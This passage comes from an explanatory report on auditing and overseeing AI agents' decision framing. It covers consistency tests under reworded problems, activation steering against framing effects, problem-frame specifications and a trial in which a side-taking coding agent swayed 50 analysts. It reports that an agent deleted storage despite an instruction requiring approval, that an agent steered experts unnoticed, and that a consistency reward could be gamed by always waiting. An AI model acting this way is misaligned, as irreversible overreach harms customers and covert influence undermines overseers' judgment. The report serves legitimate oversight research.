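3. The auditor rewords the request without changing the facts, for example from "one script in ten fails" to "nine scripts in ten work".
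4. The auditor splits some states and merges others.
5. The auditor adds an outcome that the agent left out and that might plausibly matter.

The auditor should work out beforehand which changes ought to alter the choice, because some of them should.

| Change to the original problem | Tonight | Next week | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the chance of a fault | 90 | 80 | Tonight |
| Split "script sound" by whether it rains | 90 | 80 | Tonight |
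| Add 50 points of lost trust to the outage | 85 | 80 | Tonight |
| Add 150 points of lost trust to the outage | 75 | 80 | Next week |
| Split "script faulty" by whether the backup survives | 78 | 80 | Next week |

An agent that answers "tonight" in every row gives consistent answers, but two of them are wrong. The auditor can check the last row by merging the two backup states again. The agent should give the merged state their average of −120 and still wait. If it goes back to migrating tonight, it has probably entered zero for the merged state again.

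Rerunning requests in their original wording helps separate the effect of the frame from chance. In an invented example, an auditor runs each of 400 requests three times, twice in the original wording and once reworded. The agent's choice differs between the two identical runs in 16 cases (4 per cent), and between the first run and the reworded one in 44 cases (11 per cent). Chance alone would produce about 4 points of the 11, so the other 7 are due to the frame, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points. With only 100 requests, the margin would be about 7 points, and the auditor couldn't rule out that the wording made no difference.

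Subtracting the two rates can also miss a framing effect altogether. Suppose the agent migrates tonight with probability p under the first wording and p′ under the second. The expected gap between the two rates of disagreement is

[p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p)] − 2p(1 − p) = (p′ − p)(1 − 2p)

which is zero whenever p is one-half. An agent that migrates tonight in 50 per cent of runs under one wording and 90 per cent under the other disagrees with itself half the time in both comparisons. So for requests where the agent wavers, the auditor should run each wording many times and compare how often the agent picks each act.

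Any rewording, slanted or not, may slightly affect a model's choices, so neutral paraphrases make a better control than reruns alone. *Framing Matters* used this control and found that describing an option more vividly changed the choices of three small models in 9 to 17 per cent of cases, but that neutral paraphrases changed them about as often. The effect may therefore have come from the rewording rather than the vividness.

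The auditor must also check that the rewording did not change the facts. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, address a similar problem with simulated users, who can make an agent fail by being difficult or by getting the task wrong. They checked 872 conversations from an earlier test and found that the simulated user had made an error that mattered to the task in 28 per cent of them. Their method searches for kinds of user that make a particular agent fail, and discards conversations in which the user has changed the goal or the facts. Even after these exclusions, task success with GPT-5.4 fell in all 12 settings, by 6 to 34 percentage points.

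Xie and colleagues varied how users behave, not how a problem is framed, but an auditor could copy two features of their method. First, the search adapts to the agent, whereas a fixed list of rewordings may miss the ones that affect that agent most. Second, the method measures the damage on tasks not used in the search. Without this step, an auditor who tries fifty rewordings and reports the worst result would overstate the damage, because that result is partly due to chance.

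### What a consistent agent can still get wrong

Tests that compare an agent's choices with one another don't check those choices against the storage, the script or the customers. An agent that has never considered the backup will leave it out however the problem is worded, so it will pass these tests. Adding the missing outcome to the problem is the only way to expose the omission, and it works only if the auditor thinks of that outcome.

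Consistency checks on forecasts have the same limitation. Suppose an agent gives the script an 85 per cent chance of being sound and, elsewhere, a 25 per cent chance of being faulty, which adds up to 110 per cent. If it pays 0.85 for a ticket that returns 1 if the script is sound, and 0.25 for a ticket that returns 1 if the script is faulty, it spends 1.10 and gets back exactly 1. The auditor can show that at least one forecast is wrong before anybody runs the script. Similar checks apply to splits (the chance of a fault and a backup plus the chance of a fault and no backup must equal the chance of a fault) and to time (a fault this week can't be likelier than a fault this month). But an agent that gives "sound" and "faulty" a 50 per cent chance each passes these checks, even if only one script in ten is faulty.

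A developer might train a model to be consistent by rewarding it whenever two wordings of a request lead to the same choice. But an agent could earn that reward by always waiting, so the training would also need pairs of requests in which a changed fact should change the choice, and someone would have to identify those pairs.

### Steering a model away from the frame

The remedy in *Framing Matters* leaves the model's training alone and changes its internal state while it reads a problem. That state is a long list of numbers at each layer of the network. The researchers intervened about two-thirds of the way through, since framing had its largest effects in the late layers. The method has three parts:

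- A standing instruction tells the model to step back from the urgency, vividness and emotional pull of a description and let its core values guide it.
- The researchers ask the model what values it bases decisions on, record its internal state, and add a multiple of that state whenever it reads a new problem.
- They compare the model's internal states for framed and unframed versions of many problems, find the four directions in which framing moves the state most, and remove whatever part of the state lies along them.

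For example, if a state has two numbers and framing affects only the second, the original wording might give (3, 4) and an urgent wording (3, 7). Removing the framing direction sets the second number to zero, so both states become (3, 0).

The researchers tested the method on moral dilemmas, medical triage, Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. Each framed version highlighted values that favoured the option the model had first rejected, or made that option sound more immediate or vivid. The figures below are the percentages of choices that changed.

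| Model | No remedy | Told to judge objectively | Generic appeal to values | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6 | 50.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9 | 52.3 | 21.0 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3 | 53.1 | 22.0 | 21.1 |

The full method helped all three models, though it helped Mistral only slightly. For Qwen, a generic appeal to values in the system prompt produced nearly all of the gain without changing the model's internal state. Telling the models to judge objectively made the results much worse, apparently because the instruction also changed their answers to the original problems.

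A model's choices could become steadier without the frame having less influence on it. The researchers also estimated the probability of each answer and added up how far framing shifted these probabilities. With the remedy, the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.40 to 0.21 for wordings that highlighted values, but barely changed for the other two kinds. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the share of changed choices fell from 86 to 38 per cent, but the average shift under wordings about time doubled, from 0.42 to 0.85. If a model's probability of choosing an option varies between 55 and 95 per cent, its majority answer stays the same, but another small influence may change it.

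Some of the framed versions may not have preserved the facts. In one example that got full marks for quality, money for a community's "immediate needs" became money for its "enduring needs", which is a legitimate reason for a model to change its decision. The method could also weaken a model's response to real urgency, because it removes the same directions from every problem. It needs access to a model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it.

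Most of the tests offered two options, though a small extension in medical triage offered three. The researchers supplied the options and the scenario in every test, so we can't tell from the results what the method would do for an agent that writes its own decision problem. Steering also can't add a state that nobody has mentioned.

### Writing the frame before the agent starts

A company could instead fix part of the description in advance. Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, adapts a method that the software engineer Michael Jackson developed for ordinary programs. Its central formula is

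S, K ⊢ R

where R is the requirement (what should become true in the world), S is the specification (what the machine does), K is knowledge about the world, and ⊢ means that the first two together imply the third. A lift controller's specification might be to send a certain signal. The requirement is that the lift arrives safely at the right floor, which follows only if the motor, cable and doors work as K describes.

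In the PocketOS case, the specification was to delete some storage, and the requirement was a working test environment with no harm to customers. Deleting the storage could meet that requirement only if nothing else used it. An engineer who had to write down that assumption would have had an obvious thing to check.

Park thinks that nobody can finish an agent's specification in advance, because requests like "prepare for a business trip" are too vague. The company therefore writes a job description that sets out the agent's mission, authority, sources of information and standards of success. The agent completes the specification for each request from company policies, manuals and past records. After each action, it checks what changed in the world and adds the result to K. The right check depends on what the agent is dealing with. With a booking system, the agent needs proof that the booking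 went through. With a person, who can refuse, it has to propose an itinerary and wait for approval.

The evidence is two case studies, one of an agent that arranges business travel and one of an agent that supervises industrial equipment. Park calls them a conceptual proof. They can show how the method applies to a job, but not how often it would prevent a failure. The design also has a weakness, because checking after each action improves the description over time only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. By the time an agent confirms what a deletion did, the data may be gone. The job description would therefore have to require approval before any irreversible action. PocketOS's agent had a very similar instruction and deleted the data anyway, so the company would also need to block such commands in the software, as the restricted tools in the school timetable did.

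### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

A human reviewer might catch a bad description even if software can't guarantee a good one. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 analysts who specialise in inferring causes from data. Each spent about an hour using the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommend whether to extend or end it.

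The analysts had to settle four questions along the way, and both answers to each were defensible. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

| Question | One answer | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as productivity? | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How should the analyst compare farms? | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
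| Which farms count? | All members | Those in the programme |
| How much does each farm count? | In proportion to its output | Equally |

These are largely questions about what to count as the outcome, and the answers can decide the result. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent. In an invented example, the programme raises yield per hectare by 5 per cent and operating costs per hectare by 3 per cent. Yield per unit of cost then rises by 1.05/1.03 − 1, or about 1.9 per cent. The programme meets the board's target if productivity means yield per hectare, but not if it means yield per unit of cost.

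For each analyst and each question, a coin toss decided which answer the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that answer, and the analysts didn't know its side had been assigned. Across the four analytical decisions, they chose the agent's answer 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

A fifth coin toss set the agent's lean on the final recommendation. The effect was smaller, at 17 points, and a gap that large could arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time (p = 0.069). But the agent had other ways to influence the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, its sides on the four earlier questions predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have predicted 61 per cent.

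Few analysts acknowledged the agent's part in this. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts still recalled most of their decisions accurately. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), those who followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

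The trial doesn't show whether the analysts were persuaded or passive. Both answers to each question were defensible, so an analyst who accepted a good argument made no mistake. Still, a coin flip determined which argument each analyst heard, and on 39 per cent of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Unlike ordinary agents, the agent had instructions to take a side, and every analyst did the same task with invented data in an unfamiliar field. KIberblick adds that nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' analysis experience, and that the researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. The instruction to take a side matters less than it might seem, because when the researchers ran the agent without it, the agent made the same five choices in 91 per cent of runs. An ordinary agent would therefore push analysts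 the same way, whereas the coin tosses pushed them in different directions.

### What a reviewer can see

The analysts were in a better position than most reviewers because they had the data, could have tried the other method, and were present at each decision. Someone who signs off an agent's work at the end may see only its table. In the database agent's first table, that reviewer would find correct arithmetic and no mention of a backup.

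Applying the trial's result to that case requires a further inference, because the trial's analysts chose between reasonable answers and nobody asked them to notice a missing one. They may be better at spotting errors than at resisting a reasonable argument. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55 per cent of analyses done without the agent and 6 per cent of those done with it, and says the median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The coin tosses decided only which side the agent took, so they don't support this comparison. But if the difference is real, a company that banned agents to protect its experts' judgement might get worse analyses.

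Asking reviewers whether the agent influenced them won't help much. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing listing prices that the researchers had altered. The prices swayed the professionals as much as the students. The students admitted it, while the professionals mostly attributed their valuations to the property, the neighbourhood and their own judgement.

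### Separate lists and second agents

The most direct remedy is for the reviewer to write down her own acts, states and outcomes before she sees the agent's. Herdağdelen and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that agents ask for the expert's view first or give the best case for each option. Turner proposes a standing instruction in the agent's configuration file, telling it to make its choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The trial varied only the side the agent took, so it doesn't show whether any of these remedies works. But it suggests that forming a view first isn't enough, because 60 per cent of analysts who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

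If the reviewer writes her list before reading the agent's, comparing the two can help estimate how many dangers both missed, even if she later changes her mind about her own list. Suppose, in another invented example, that the agent lists eight dangers, the reviewer independently lists six, and four appear on both lists. She found half of the agent's eight, which suggests that her six are about half of all the dangers, so the estimated total is 8 × 6/4 = 12. The two lists together contain ten, so about two are probably still missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. If the reviewer reads the agent's list first and copies her six from it, the same calculation gives 8 × 6/6 = 8, and nothing seems to be missing. The estimate is also too low when both lists omit the same obscure danger for the same reason.

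The main difficulty with asking several agents instead of a person is that they may all make the same mistake. Ten copies of an agent that makes the same five choices nine times out of ten will mostly agree, and their agreement is little evidence that they are right. Agents from different companies may do better. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, Alizadeh (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on one research question, with an ordinary prompt and again with a biased one, and recorded 193 analytical decisions. Between the two prompts, Claude Code's rate of adopting a choice changed by at least 25 percentage points on 24 of the decisions and Codex's on two, and the two agents' changes were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). If that holds generally, a bias that changes one agent's choices would often make it disagree with the other. But random variation would also produce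 a correlation near zero, and Alizadeh treats these patterns as descriptive because there were so few runs.

A company can measure how far its reviewers defer to an agent. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians got advice from an AI system on every case except one chosen at random, so the researchers could see what they did unaided. A company could similarly hide the agent's table on a random sample of decisions until the reviewer had written her own. To test whether reviewers catch omissions, it could run a practice exercise and remove a state it knows is important, such as the loss of the backup, from some of the tables. It could then count how many reviewers notice the omission when they see the agent's table first, and how many do when they start from a blank page.
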